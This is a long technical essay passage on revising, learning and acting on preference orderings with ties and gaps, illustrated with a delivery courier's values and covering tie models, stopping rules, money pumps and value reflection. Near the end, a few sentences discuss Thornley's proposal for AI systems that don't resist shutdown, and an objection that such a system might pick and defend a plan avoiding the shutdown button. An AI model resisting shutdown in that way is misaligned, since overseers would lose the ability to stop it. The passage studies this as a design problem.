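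The courier could always give safety places 1 and 2, the next level 3 and 4, the level after that 4 and 5, and so on. After the first report, punctuality, economy and quiet share places 3 and 4. A second report in favor of quiet puts it at 3 and the other two at 4, which gives safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy. A third report changes nothing, because safety's unfavorable place still ranks above quiet's favorable one. This is closer to what the designers want than any of the three standard operators, but it works because they chose the places with this outcome in mind.

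### Storing the reasons behind the ordering

The designers could instead store the reasons for the ordering and compute the ordering from them whenever they need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) calls such models two-layer structures because they contain both preferences and the priorities, properties or values that justify them.

The simplest version is the priority sequence that de Jongh and Liu use, a list of yes-or-no conditions with the most important first. Of two states, the better one is the one that satisfies the first condition on which they differ. A sequence for the courier is

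safe; punctual or economical; punctual and economical; quiet.

Together, the two middle conditions show how many of the tied values a delivery serves, so this list ranks the 16 kinds of delivery in the same order as before. The designers can now revise the list directly.

| Change to the list | Effect on the ordering |
|---|---|
| Put "quiet" first | Quiet outranks everything |
| Put "quiet" just after "safe" | safety ≻ quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy |
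| Replace everything after "safe" with "at least one", "at least two" and "all three" of punctual, economical and quiet | safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet |
| Add "private" at the end | Privacy breaks the remaining ties |

The first change has exactly the same effect as lexicographic revision by "quiet". Van Benthem credits this result to Liu, who wrote *A Two-Level Perspective on Preference*. The result explains why lexicographic revision overshoots. Lexicographic revision always puts the new reason at the front of the list, even if the evidence supports only a place further down.

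Priority graphs generalize these lists by allowing conditions that aren't ranked against each other. One state is at least as good as another if, for every condition that only the second satisfies, there is a more important condition that only the first satisfies. *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* (2019) cites Liu's theorem that every reflexive and transitive ordering, including one with gaps, comes from some priority graph. If "punctual" and "economical" are separate, unranked conditions below "safe", there is a gap between a delivery that is only punctual and one that is only economical. To make them tie, the designers need compound conditions such as "punctual or economical", which are awkward to edit if one of the values is later removed.

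*Bringing Belief Base Change into Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2019) notes that different graphs can produce the same ordering. For example, swapping the two middle conditions in the courier's list leaves the ordering unchanged. An agent that keeps only the ordering therefore can't recover the reasons behind it, and may not know what to change when one of those reasons disappears. Booth and Chandler make a related objection to the three standard operators, which treat the ordering as all that matters about an agent's state. Two agents may rank everything the same way for different reasons, and the same news could reasonably change their rankings in different ways.

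An agent that keeps its reasons in a list can give one up simply by deleting it. The courier that ranked punctuality first and quiet second had the list "punctual; quiet". If it deletes "punctual", both quiet deliveries tie for first and both loud ones tie for last. None of the contractions in the earlier table produced this result.

But the two layers don't always match. Liu asked whether every change of a certain well-behaved kind to the ordering has a counterpart in the priority graph. Souza and colleagues studied contractions and showed that not every such change does. The designers can avoid the problem by always editing the reasons and recomputing the ordering. If they edit the ordering instead, there may be no general rule for making the matching change to the graph.

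Storing reasons also saves space, because thirty yes-or-no conditions can distinguish more than a billion states but take up only thirty lines in the priority sequence. The courier can keep one graph for what is plausible and another for what is desirable, as *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming* does for software agents. A new noise measurement then changes the plausibility graph, and a new judgement about how much quiet matters changes the desirability graph.

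## Breaking and keeping ties when the evidence is noisy

The operators that revise a whole ordering accept each input in full. That suits a dispatcher's instruction, but not one resident's answer to a survey. Suppose residents rank quiet above economy in 60% of their answers and economy above quiet in the rest. A courier that always adopted the latest answer would rank quiet higher only 60% of the time, and would reverse the two values after 48% of new answers. The majority of 101 independent answers would rank quiet higher about 98% of the time. So the designers should count the answers for each pair of values, and change the ordering only when a count is lopsided enough.

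Suppose a first report has raised quiet to a tie with punctuality and economy, giving safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ∼ quiet. Twelve residents then compare quiet with economy. Seven rank quiet higher, two rank economy higher, and three call them equal.

### Estimating strengths when some answers are ties

In the Bradley–Terry model, which has also been used to learn alignments, item i beats item j with probability αᵢ/(αᵢ + αⱼ), where αᵢ and αⱼ are positive strengths. The model doesn't allow ties. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes one fix, which is to count a tie as half a win for each side. Two older extensions add a tie as a third outcome.

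Rao and Kupper (1967) supposed that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold, and declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller. In their model

P(i beats j) = αᵢ/(αᵢ + ναⱼ), with ν ≥ 1,

and ties take up the remaining probability. This is close in spirit to a semiorder, except that the judge's perception also varies at random. Davidson (1970) instead put the three outcomes in the proportions

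i wins : j wins : tie = αᵢ : αⱼ : δ√(αᵢαⱼ).

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that Davidson wanted to keep Luce's choice axiom, under which the ratio of the two win probabilities equals the ratio of the strengths. The Rao–Kupper model violates that axiom.

For a single pair, Davidson's model can match the observed counts exactly, so the estimates follow directly. The strength ratio of quiet to economy is 7/2 = 3.5, and the tie parameter is δ = 3/√(7 × 2) ≈ 0.80. By a formula in Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, two values of equal strength would tie with probability δ/(2 + δ), here about 0.29. (Chen and colleagues write the tie term with 2ν in place of δ, so their parameter would be 0.40.)

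| Treatment of the three ties | Estimated strength ratio, quiet to economy |
|---|---|
| Half a win each | 2.43 |
| Rao–Kupper, with ν ≈ 1.89 | 2.65 |
| Davidson, with δ ≈ 0.80 | 3.5 |

All three put quiet first, but the estimate that quiet is 3.5 times as strong depends on the model as well as the residents. Strength here measures how reliably people rank one value above another, not the rate at which they would trade quiet for money.

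The three ties don't change Davidson's ratio. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) explains this by splitting the model into two questions, whether the judge calls a tie and, if not, which item wins. The Rao–Kupper threshold affects both. But when several pairs share one δ, ties do carry information about strength, because two items that tie unusually often are probably close in strength.

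If residents compare every pair of values equally often, Davidson's model also gives the same ranking as a points table with two points for a win and one for a tie. For questions that offer three or more values, Firth and colleagues add a separate parameter for each size of tie. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) still lists ties among the challenges of training language models on rankings of more than two responses.

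If safety wins every comparison, its best-fitting strength is infinite. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) deals with cases like this by adding a small penalty to the likelihood. Another remedy is a prior equivalent to giving each value one extra win and one extra loss against an average opponent.

These models allow residents to answer "equal", but the estimated strengths will almost never be exactly equal, so sorting them gives a strict order. The designers need a separate rule to put ties in the ordering.

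### How many answers it takes to break a tie

Let *p* be the probability that a resident who picks a side picks quiet. Davidson and Solomon (1973), in *A Bayesian approach to paired comparison experimentation*, represent prior beliefs about such probabilities with the conjugate family of distributions, which keeps its form as data come in. For a single pair this is the Beta family. Its simplest member is the uniform distribution, which makes every value of *p* equally likely. Starting from that prior, after *a* answers for quiet and *b* for economy, the probability that *p* exceeds 1/2 equals the chance that *a* + *b* + 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most *a* heads. With 7 answers for quiet and 2 for economy, it is 1 − 56/1024, or 0.945.

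| Quiet to economy, ties set aside | Probability that quiet is stronger | 95% rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 0 | 0.750 | keep the tie |
| 7 to 2 | 0.945 | keep the tie |
| 8 to 2 | 0.967 | break the tie |
| 4 to 0 | 0.969 | break the tie |

A single answer reaches only 0.75. The answer that moves the count from 7–2 to 8–2 changes the ordering only because nine others came before it.

The calculation assumes independent answers, so twelve neighbors who discussed the van with each other provide less evidence than twelve who didn't. The arithmetic is the same whether the two dissenters made a mistake or really do care more about economy. If they do, p is the share of residents who side with quiet, and breaking the tie means siding with the majority, which is a decision about fairness as well as statistics.

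Checking too often is a bigger danger. Suppose the two values really are equal, so each answer is a coin toss. The first four answers will all favor the same value one time in eight, and that is enough to break the tie. If the designers check after every answer and never stop, the rule will eventually break every true tie.

Checking many pairs has a similar effect. Wainer (2022), in *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms*, calculates that 100 independent tests, each with a 5% error rate, give at least one false result 99.4% of the time. With the courier's six pairs, the figure is 26%. The usual correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, which for six pairs would raise the 95% threshold to about 99.2%. Quiet wouldn't reach that until it led 11 to 2. This correction is probably too strict, because the pairs aren't independent. If quiet beats punctuality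 and punctuality beats economy, then quiet also beats economy.

### Shown equal, or not yet distinguished

The courier keeps its tie at 7 to 2, but it would be a mistake to conclude that quiet and economy matter equally. Wainer complains that researchers often make this mistake with significance tests, where a null result means only that the sample was too small to reveal a difference.

The uniform prior can't detect equality because it gives zero probability to p being exactly 1/2. Suppose the designers instead start with even odds that the two values are exactly equal, and spread the other half of their belief uniformly. After 7 to 2, the probability of equality falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. After 8 to 2, where the 95% rule breaks the tie, it is still 0.33. After 24 to 6, which is the same four-to-one split, it would be below 0.02. So the 95% rule suits ties that the designers chose because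 they lacked evidence. If they thought hard before judging two values equal, they should require stronger evidence than 8 to 2 to break the tie.

The designers also don't need exact equality. Wainer uses a region of practical equivalence, a range of p within which the difference is too small to matter. If the designers choose 0.4 to 0.6, the 7-to-2 result puts only about 16% of the probability inside that range. Getting 95% inside would take more than 90 answers, even if they split evenly, whereas four unanimous residents can break a tie.

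This gives a stopping rule with three possible results:

1. Before the survey, fix the threshold, the size of each batch of answers and the maximum number.
2. After each batch, break the tie if either value is stronger with probability at least 0.95 (or more, if there will be many checks).
3. Mark the tie as confirmed if p lies between 0.4 and 0.6 with probability at least 0.95.
4. At the maximum, leave the ordering as it is and mark the pair as undecided.

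The designers store the marks beside the ordering, and the next survey can concentrate on the undecided pairs.

### When pairwise ties don't fit into levels

Now suppose quiet leads economy by 8 to 2, quiet leads punctuality by 6 to 3, and punctuality leads economy by 6 to 3. A 6-to-3 lead gives a probability of only 0.83, so the rule produces

quiet ≻ economy, quiet ∼ punctuality, punctuality ∼ economy.

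As in a semiorder, these ties don't divide the values into levels. Merging all values connected by a chain of ties would restore the levels, but it would put all three values in the same level and discard the only comparison supported by strong evidence.

Another quick fix is to tie any two items whose estimated scores differ by less than some ε. This produces the same chains of ties, and Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025) object in *Learning when to rank* that it gives no statistical reason for grouping the items. The size of a difference alone doesn't show whether it is well established or due to luck.

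Morel-Balbi and Kirkley estimate the levels directly. All the items on a level share one Bradley–Terry strength, and the prior penalizes extra levels. Their algorithm starts with every item on its own level. At each step it merges the two neighboring levels whose merger most improves the penalized fit, or worsens it least, until one level remains. It returns the best ranking it found.

The algorithm was tested on 50 simulated items in three true levels, with 20 simulated data sets for each setting. When comparisons were scarce, it put all 50 items on one level. As comparisons accumulated, it recovered the three levels, and it needed fewer comparisons when the levels were further apart. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model returned 50 separate ranks throughout. The algorithm can therefore recover an ordering with ties given enough data, but when data are scarce, a tie means only that the items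 have not yet been distinguished.

For four values, the prior gives a probability of 1/4 to a four-way tie and 1/144 to safety ≻ punctuality ∼ economy ≻ quiet. With few answers, the algorithm would therefore tie safety with the other three values. The designers have good reasons for ranking safety first, and should build them into the prior before the courier uses this method.

Santi and Friel (2025), in *The Bradley-Terry Stochastic Block Model*, also group items into levels, but keep a probability for each possible grouping instead of returning only the best. Their program moves one item at a time between levels, sometimes creating a new level or emptying an old one, and visits each grouping roughly in proportion to its probability. They applied it to 23 seasons of men's professional tennis, with 105 players in each. In most seasons the players fell into three or four levels. The top level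 was small from the mid-2000s to 2018 and has grown since. The grouped model also predicted results better than the ordinary one, but this test can't show that it found the players' true levels, because nobody knows what those are.

With three values, the designers can do the whole calculation by hand. There are 13 weak orders of quiet, punctuality and economy. Suppose that all 13 are equally likely at first, that residents agree with a true ranking 70% of the time, and that they split evenly on a true tie. The three counts above then give:

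| Ordering below safety | Probability | Route |
|---|---|---|
| quiet ≻ punctuality ≻ economy | 0.40 | B |
| quiet ≻ punctuality ∼ economy | 0.25 | B |
| quiet ∼ punctuality ≻ economy | 0.25 | B |
| quiet ≻ economy ≻ punctuality | 0.03 | B |
| punctuality ≻ quiet ≻ economy | 0.03 | A |
| all three tied | 0.03 | B |
| the other seven together | 0.01 | A or B |

No single ordering has a probability as high as 0.5, but the probability is 0.96 both that quiet ranks above economy and that the courier should take route B over route A. The designers can therefore choose the route without settling on one ordering. Every ordering in the table is transitive, so the problem with chains of ties does not arise.

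This approach makes storage and explanation harder. Ten values have over 100 million weak orders, so the designers would have to sample them, as Santi and Friel do. A customer who asks what the courier cares about most also wants one answer. Santi and Friel handle this by reporting the grouping with the smallest expected distance from the true one, along with a range of nearby groupings that the data support about as well.

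For the courier, I'd keep the probabilities over whole orderings, and publish a single ordering from them with the undecided pairs marked.

### Learning a lexicographic order by elimination

The evidence may be choices between routes instead of answers about values. Suppose the designers watch a human driver who decides lexicographically, with no ties between values. The driver takes route A, with scores (8, 9, 3, 2) for safety, punctuality, economy and quiet, over route B, with scores (8, 5, 6, 9). Safety is equal, and A is ahead only on punctuality, so punctuality must come before both economy and quiet. This leaves 8 of the 24 possible orders of the four values.

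Route C scores (7, 9, 9, 9). If the driver also chooses A over C, safety must come before economy and quiet, and 4 orders remain. Choosing B over C puts safety before punctuality and leaves 2 orders. These differ only in whether economy or quiet ranks higher, and no choice among A, B and C can show which order is right. To find out, the designers would need two routes that match on safety and punctuality, one cheaper and the other quieter.

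Even with many values, a simple search can quickly find a strict order that fits all the observed choices, if one exists, without listing every possible order. The search picks a value that never favors the rejected option in any of the choices, ranks it first, drops the choices it settles, and repeats with the remaining values and choices.

The method fails if the driver makes a single mistake. If the driver absent-mindedly takes B over A, the designers strike out all 8 orders that put punctuality ahead of economy and quiet, including the true one, and no later choice can bring it back. Further correct choices may then eliminate all the remaining orders.

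*Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists* (Moussa and Liu, 2019) looks instead for the order that gets the most choices right. It gives an exact algorithm based on dynamic programming and a faster genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm's results came very close to the exact ones and predicted new preferences better than a greedy method. The problem is hard in general because, when every choice sets one value against one other, it amounts to finding the ranking that violates the fewest pairwise votes, which is NP-hard.

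Learning can be easier from other kinds of data. In *The complexity of unsupervised learning of lexicographic preferences*, Fargier, Gimenez and colleagues (2022) assume the learner sees only what people chose and looks for a model that ranks those choices as high as possible. Their models are trees, where the next value consulted can depend on how the option did on earlier ones. They prove that the number of examples needed grows at most logarithmically with the number of attributes, so a long list of candidate values needn't require a huge number of examples. They also prove that the best non-branching tree can be found in polynomial time. These results matter little for the courier, since a program can check 24 orders instantly.

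Instead of striking orders out, we can make them less probable. If the driver makes a mistake 10% of the time, one choice of A over B raises the probability that punctuality comes before both economy and quiet from 0.33 to 0.82. A later choice of B over A brings it back to 0.33.

Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, build noise into every level. An option counts as significantly better at level i with probability

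1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(d − εᵢ))),

where d is its lead at that level, εᵢ is the smallest lead that matters and aᵢ controls the noise. This is Rao and Kupper's threshold again, except that here a tie passes the decision down to the next level. The method also learns what the levels measure, while most earlier work needed a list of attributes and learned only their order. That helps if the designers have overlooked a value, but they then have to work out which of the learned levels, if any, is "quiet".

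Ties between values can produce choices that look just like slips. When scores are added within the tied level, the courier's original ordering ranks A above B, and route G, with scores (8, 6, 6, 9), above route F, with (8, 7, 3, 2). In a strict order, choosing A over B requires punctuality to come before both economy and quiet, but choosing G over F requires at least one of those two to come before punctuality. The two choices together therefore rule out all 24 strict orders, even though neither was a slip.

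If the designers allow ties and assume that the agent adds scores within a level, only 5 of the 75 weak orders fit the same two choices. A third choice, A over C, leaves only the courier's own ranking. This result depends on the exchange rate between punctuality and economy implied by adding the scores.

### Training on ties and conflicts

Machine-learning researchers have used the same models to train AI systems on preferences. Direct preference optimisation adjusts a language model so that it favors the better response in each of many pairs, and developers usually discard pairs in which neither response is clearly better. In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of keeping them. They had a model write 32 translations of each sentence, and used an automatic quality score to pick a clear pair (the best and the worst) and a tied pair (the two closest in quality). Adding the tied pairs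 made the translations worse under ordinary training, which uses the Bradley–Terry model, but not when the researchers replaced that model with Rao–Kupper or Davidson.

The trained models also got better at recognising ties. Under the Rao–Kupper rule, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87.1% of new clear pairs but 33.1% of tied ones. A model trained on both kinds with that rule scored 74.5% and 71.7%. Chen and colleagues fixed the rate at which equal translations should tie at one half rather than estimating it. The model learned when two *translations* are about equally good, but the experiment didn't separate fluency from accuracy or rank one above the other.

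In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let a person comparing two sequences of actions answer "incomparable" when the objectives conflict, as well as "better", "worse" or "indifferent". Their model uses the difference between the two sequences on each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the sum of these differences grows, and "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences vary more from one objective to another.

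For example, A beats B by 4 on punctuality and loses by 3 on economy. With plausible settings (α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5 in the paper's notation), the model predicts the answer "incomparable" with probability 0.70, "indifferent" with 0.16, A with 0.10 and B with 0.04. People's answers can therefore distinguish a tie (indifference) from a gap in the ranking (incomparability).

But the answers don't always determine the objectives. For example, an option might score 9 for punctuality, 4 for economy and 2 for quiet. Replacing each score with twice the option's average minus the score gives 1, 6 and 8. If every option's scores are changed this way, the sums and the spread of the differences stay the same, so all four answers keep exactly the same probabilities. The original scores describe a punctual, noisy route and the new ones a late, quiet route, but no amount of this kind of data could distinguish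 them. Drago and colleagues prove that with two objectives, the data determine everything except which objective is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the data equally well.

Even when the data don't determine the individual objectives, they do determine their sum, so a policy that is best for the learned sum is also best for the true one. Policies that are best for weights close enough to equal are also Pareto optimal for the true objectives, meaning no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. These guarantees assume that training finds the right answer distribution. But Drago and colleagues also prove that with two or more objectives, no model meeting their basic requirements gives a convex loss, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

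As with the simulated drivers' weights, this method can therefore produce good behavior without recovering an ordering of the values.

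## Acting consistently while the ordering changes

An agent can make a series of choices that each fit its ordering and still end up worse off by its own standards. This can happen when the ordering has gaps or when it changes between choices.

### Swapping across a gap

In the toll example, the motorway at the discounted toll (m⁺) is better than the motorway at the full toll (m), and the back road (b) is unranked against both. A courier that compares routes by dominance within the tied level has gaps like these in its ranking of routes, even though it ranks all its values.

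The courier's ordering can expose it to what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose the courier has booked m⁺, and a dispatcher offers to swap m⁺ for b, and then b for m. Neither swap goes against the courier's ordering, but if it accepts both, it pays ten cents more for the trip it already had.

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson accepts that this pump doesn't force a loss, because the courier can refuse the second swap. Gustafsson still argues that the first swap is irrational:

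1. It is irrational to end up with m when m⁺ was available for nothing.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's preferences aren't, at least one of the choices is irrational.
3. The second choice isn't irrational. By then m⁺ is gone, only the remaining options should count, and m and b are unranked.
4. So the first choice is irrational. Its status can't depend on what the courier later does, so it is irrational even if the courier would have kept b.

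The courier should therefore never give up an option if doing so leaves it to choose between a worse version of that option and something it doesn't prefer to the worse version. This precaution stops the simple pump, but Gustafsson builds a longer one that exploits the precaution. Suppose the courier has booked the motorway, and the gap between the motorway and the back road remains with fees of up to 20 cents. The courier knows that it will get four offers in turn, and that accepting one ends the sequence.

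| Choice | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept offer 1 | motorway, 10-cent fee |
| Accept offer 2 | motorway, 20-cent fee |
| Accept offer 3 | back road, no fee |
| Accept offer 4 | back road, 10-cent fee |
| Refuse all four | motorway, no fee |

The courier reasons backwards from offer 4, which it might accept or refuse. Refusing offer 3 therefore risks paying a fee to take the back road, so it would accept offer 3 as a precaution. At offer 2 it is effectively choosing between the motorway with a 20-cent fee and the free back road, and might take either. Refusing offer 1 therefore risks the 20-cent fee, so it accepts offer 1 and pays ten cents for a motorway trip it could have had for nothing.

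Gustafsson concludes that rational agents have no gaps. But it is strange to pay ten cents for protection against offers one could decline. The courier pays only because it can't count on itself to decline them. It can't count on itself because, under step 3, the options it has already refused don't matter.

### Remembering refused options

Elliott Thornley rejects that step in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) and proposes that an agent should never choose an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up m⁺, the courier can take b but not m. In the longer pump, it can't accept the 20-cent fee after refusing the 10-cent one, or pay for the back road after refusing a free trip on it. If the courier refuses offer 1, it now gets a free trip on one of the two roads, and neither is worse than paying ten cents for the motorway.

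Thornley proves that the rule never makes the courier choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which trades are coming and can reason backwards. Suppose the courier gives up m⁺ for a later choice between two options, x and y. Because it foresees that choice, it would do this only if at least one of them was no worse than m⁺. If x is worse than m⁺, the rule requires y. Choosing y would go against the courier's preferences only if y were worse than x. But then, by transitivity, y would also be worse than m⁺, and the courier wouldn't have given up m⁺.

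*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) applies a similar rule to whole plans. It builds on Strong Maximality, a rule from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). Under this rule, an agent first discards every option that is strictly worse than another, then discards anything that ties with a discarded option. Petersen adds that the agent must not switch to a plan that was strictly worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier point. In the longer pump, every plan with a fee is worse than some plan without one, so the courier discards all the plans with fees at the start.

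Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up with an outcome strictly worse than another it could have secured. The result also holds when plans have uncertain outcomes. One version requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, but this condition is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards.

The drawback is that identical situations can require different choices. Suppose two couriers both hold b and can swap it for m. The one that gave up m⁺ to get b has to refuse, while the one that started with b can accept. Gustafsson would say that the first courier is honoring a sunk cost. The designers also have to store the refused options, and a courier that loses this record in a restart can be pumped again. Still, a short list of refused offers takes little memory, so this seems a small drawback compared with having to invent an exchange rate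 between minutes and euros.

### Whether the rule fills the gaps

After giving up m⁺ for b, the courier refuses m, just as it would if it ranked b above m. If enough choices had this effect, the courier might behave as though its ranking had no gaps. Petersen calls this worry trammelling, and answers that it rests on confusing what an agent chose with what it was allowed to choose. Suppose a mule can't compare hay with water and sets off towards the hay. We can now predict that it will end up at the hay, but it could just as well have picked the water.

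A commenter on the post objects that this only moves the completion to the start. The objection matters for Thornley's proposal, which aims to build AI systems that don't resist shutdown by giving them a gap between outcomes where someone presses the shutdown button and outcomes where nobody does. If the system picks a plan in which nobody presses the button and then defends that plan, the fact that it could have picked another is little reassurance. The objection matters much less for the courier, whose designers accept either road.

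Options the agent didn't foresee can fill gaps in a stronger sense, because they weren't part of any original plan. Petersen shows that no further gaps fill when the agent discovers new branches but no new outcomes. New outcomes can fill gaps only up to a limit if the outcomes fall into classes, with all outcomes ranked within a class and none ranked across classes. The agent then stays free to choose among at least as many outcomes as there are classes.

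The courier's routes don't divide up like this. The back road and the motorway at full toll are unranked, but a toll-free motorway trip would probably be better than the back road and is certainly better than the motorway at full toll. So this limit doesn't apply to the most familiar kind of gap, where a large enough improvement to one option makes it better than the other.

### Subagents that veto each other

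*Why Not Subagents?*, by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that agents with gaps in their preferences have a reason to fill them. Wentworth had earlier defended such agents, describing them as committees whose members can each veto a trade. In the paper's example, John and David share a pizza and value the toppings as follows.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
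| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David, acting as a committee, get several offers to replace their current pizza with a random one, and they accept only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni, and the committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings.

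Suppose John agrees not to use the first veto and David agrees not to use the second. They can randomize the agreement so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. For example, say they start with cheese and get three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. If John always gives up the first veto and David gives up the second with probability 7/9, the chance of ending with mushroom falls from 10.4% to 5.6%, and the chance of pepperoni rises from 23.2% to 28.0%. The other chances stay the same, so both gain.

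Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any ordering in which one option beats another and a third is unranked against both. They list several weak points. The members ignore the future when they trade but plan for it when they make the agreement, and they need to share beliefs about which offers will come.

The argument also depends on the committee refusing every swap across a gap. An agent following Thornley's rule may swap mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni, since pepperoni is better than the mushroom it gave up. When offers are random, though, refusing all such swaps does worse than the randomized agreement, so an agent that compares whole plans has to decide in advance how it will treat anchovy. This is close to what Wentworth and Lorell mean by completing its preferences.

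### Why ties are safer

Ties in a weak order don't cause these losses. If m and b tie, then m⁺ is better than b, and the courier refuses the first swap.

This protection works only if a small improvement breaks the tie. Gustafsson points out that indifference that persists after small changes is as exploitable as a gap. A courier that ignores differences of up to five minutes would swap a 10:00 delivery for one at 10:04, and then swap that for one at 10:08, which it ranks below the 10:00 delivery.

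Recording gaps as ties can also leave the courier with nothing to choose. Suppose its options are x, y and z, with x ≻ y, and nobody has been able to rank z against either of the others. If the designers record both undecided pairs as ties, Strong Maximality discards y because x beats it, then z because it ties with y, and then x because it ties with z. If they record gaps, x and z remain. Bradley shows that the rule always leaves at least one option if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of "at least as good as" contains a strict preference. The two ties create such a cycle, which recording gaps avoids.

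### Paying to switch and switching back

Thornley's proof assumes that the ordering stays the same. Suppose the courier gives up m⁺ for b, and new evidence then leads it to rank m above b. The rule still forbids m, because m is worse than m⁺. The courier must therefore stay on a road it now considers worse, to avoid losing ten cents. The designers could clear the list of refused options after each revision, but then the courier can lose money if someone later reverses a revision.

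Suppose the courier has booked route A for one o'clock. At ten it raises quiet to second place and pays €1 to switch to route B. At noon it returns to the old ordering and pays €1 to switch back. It now has its original route and €2 less, which is worse under both orderings. A courier that always adopted the latest survey answer and rebooked at every reversal would pay about €48 per 100 answers.

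If the courier knew at ten that its ordering would change back at noon, paying for the first switch was a mistake, since the van wasn't leaving until one. A dispatcher who knows when the ordering changes could sell it the same two switches every day. The courier can avoid this by looking ahead and keeping route A.

If instead both changes came from surveys whose results nobody could predict, the €2 loss may just be bad luck. Each switch was reasonable given what the courier knew, and a dispatcher who knew no more than the courier couldn't have planned to profit from the switches. Thornley similarly argues that a loss from not knowing which trades are coming needn't show any defect in the agent's preferences. Petersen adds that an agent without gaps would have the same regrets. But if the courier knew at ten that a second survey was due at noon, and switching would cost the same then, it should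 have waited.

If the courier knows that better evidence will lead it to a certain ordering by noon, why doesn't it adopt that ordering now? Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle is the corresponding requirement for belief. An agent that knows its future probabilities should already have them, and if it doesn't know them, its current probability should equal the average of the ones it expects.

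The survey of quiet and economy meets this requirement. At 7 answers to 2, the next answer favors quiet with probability 8/11, which would raise the probability that quiet is stronger from 0.945 to 0.967. Otherwise it falls to 0.887. The average is

(8/11) × 0.967 + (3/11) × 0.887 ≈ 0.945.

But the *published* ordering doesn't meet it. The rule breaks the tie at 0.95, so the next answer has a 73% chance of putting quiet on top and no chance of putting economy on top. Someone who watches the count can predict the direction of the change. This is another reason to choose routes from the probabilities.

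### When it pays to think about one's values

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, apply a reflection principle to values and prove that thinking about them before acting has positive expected value. They use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, in which acts, states of the world and outcomes are all propositions, each with a probability and a utility. Any proposition can divide into more specific ones. An agent that has only considered "take the back road" can divide it into "take it before ten at night" and "take it after ten". (They call this refinement, but it divides an act and doesn't fill gaps in an ordering.)

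Before the agent thinks about act A, it doesn't know which utilities u₁ and u₂ it will give to the two versions, or which probabilities p₁ and p₂. The Refinement Reflection Principle requires its current utility for A to equal the average that it expects to arrive at:

U₀(A) = E[(p₁u₁ + p₂u₂)/(p₁ + p₂)].

So the agent may expect to change its mind about A, but it can't expect the value it places on A to rise or fall on average. A second assumption is that u₁ and u₂ have a continuous distribution, so they are equal with probability zero.

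According to the theorem, if A is one of the agent's best acts, dividing it raises the expected utility of the best available act. This holds because the agent can then choose the better version of A, whose utility is max(u₁, u₂). The larger of two different numbers is greater than their weighted average, and the expected weighted average is U₀(A), the utility of the best act before the division.

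For example, suppose the courier's best option is the back road, which it values at 6. It thinks early and late trips are equally likely and that one will turn out to be worth 8 and the other 4, but it doesn't yet know which. The average stays at 6, but after thinking about it the courier can choose the trip worth 8.

Dividing an act can also remove a conflict between people. In London and Mohseni's example, an arborist and a baker both want a rare orange, and each expects to gain only what the other loses. On reflection, they find that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind. If each places 80% of the orange's value on the part they prefer, giving them those parts provides each with 80% of the value, compared with 50% from cutting the orange in half.

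Conflicts between an agent's own values can disappear in the same way. "Take route A" might divide into a diesel trip and an electric one. If the electric trip matched route B on quiet and economy and arrived earlier, the courier would choose it under any ranking of those values. London and Mohseni prove only that this happens with positive probability when the agent's uncertainty allows for such an option.

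The main theorem assumes that thinking takes no effort. If each further division takes the same effort and gains less than the one before, the agent should continue as long as the expected gain outweighs the effort. The paper's formula for when to stop is off by one, since it gives zero divisions when only the first is worth the effort. The agent also has to be able to choose between the two versions of an option that a division produces. A courier who divides "take the back road" into a quiet night and a loud one can't do this, because the courier doesn't control whether the night is quiet.

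The results for conflicts between people need further assumptions. One result is that when a player in a zero-sum game divides an action, both players gain on average at the equilibrium with the highest joint payoff. This result assumes that the changes in the two players' payoffs are independent, so it doesn't apply to games like chess, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

A bigger limitation for the courier is that the theorem's gains, according to London and Mohseni, come from stating more precisely the commitments an agent already has. The arborist, for example, wanted seeds all along and found a better way to get them. The residents' survey instead reversed the ranking of economy and quiet. The theorem supports looking for better options before making such a reversal, but it doesn't show that the reversal is an improvement.

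### Experiences that change the judge

The reflection principle is hardest to defend when an experience changes what a person cares about. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argues that people can't know beforehand what becoming a parent will be like for them, and that it may also change their preferences. In Paul's best-known example, you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done it say it's wonderful, but they are judging it as vampires.

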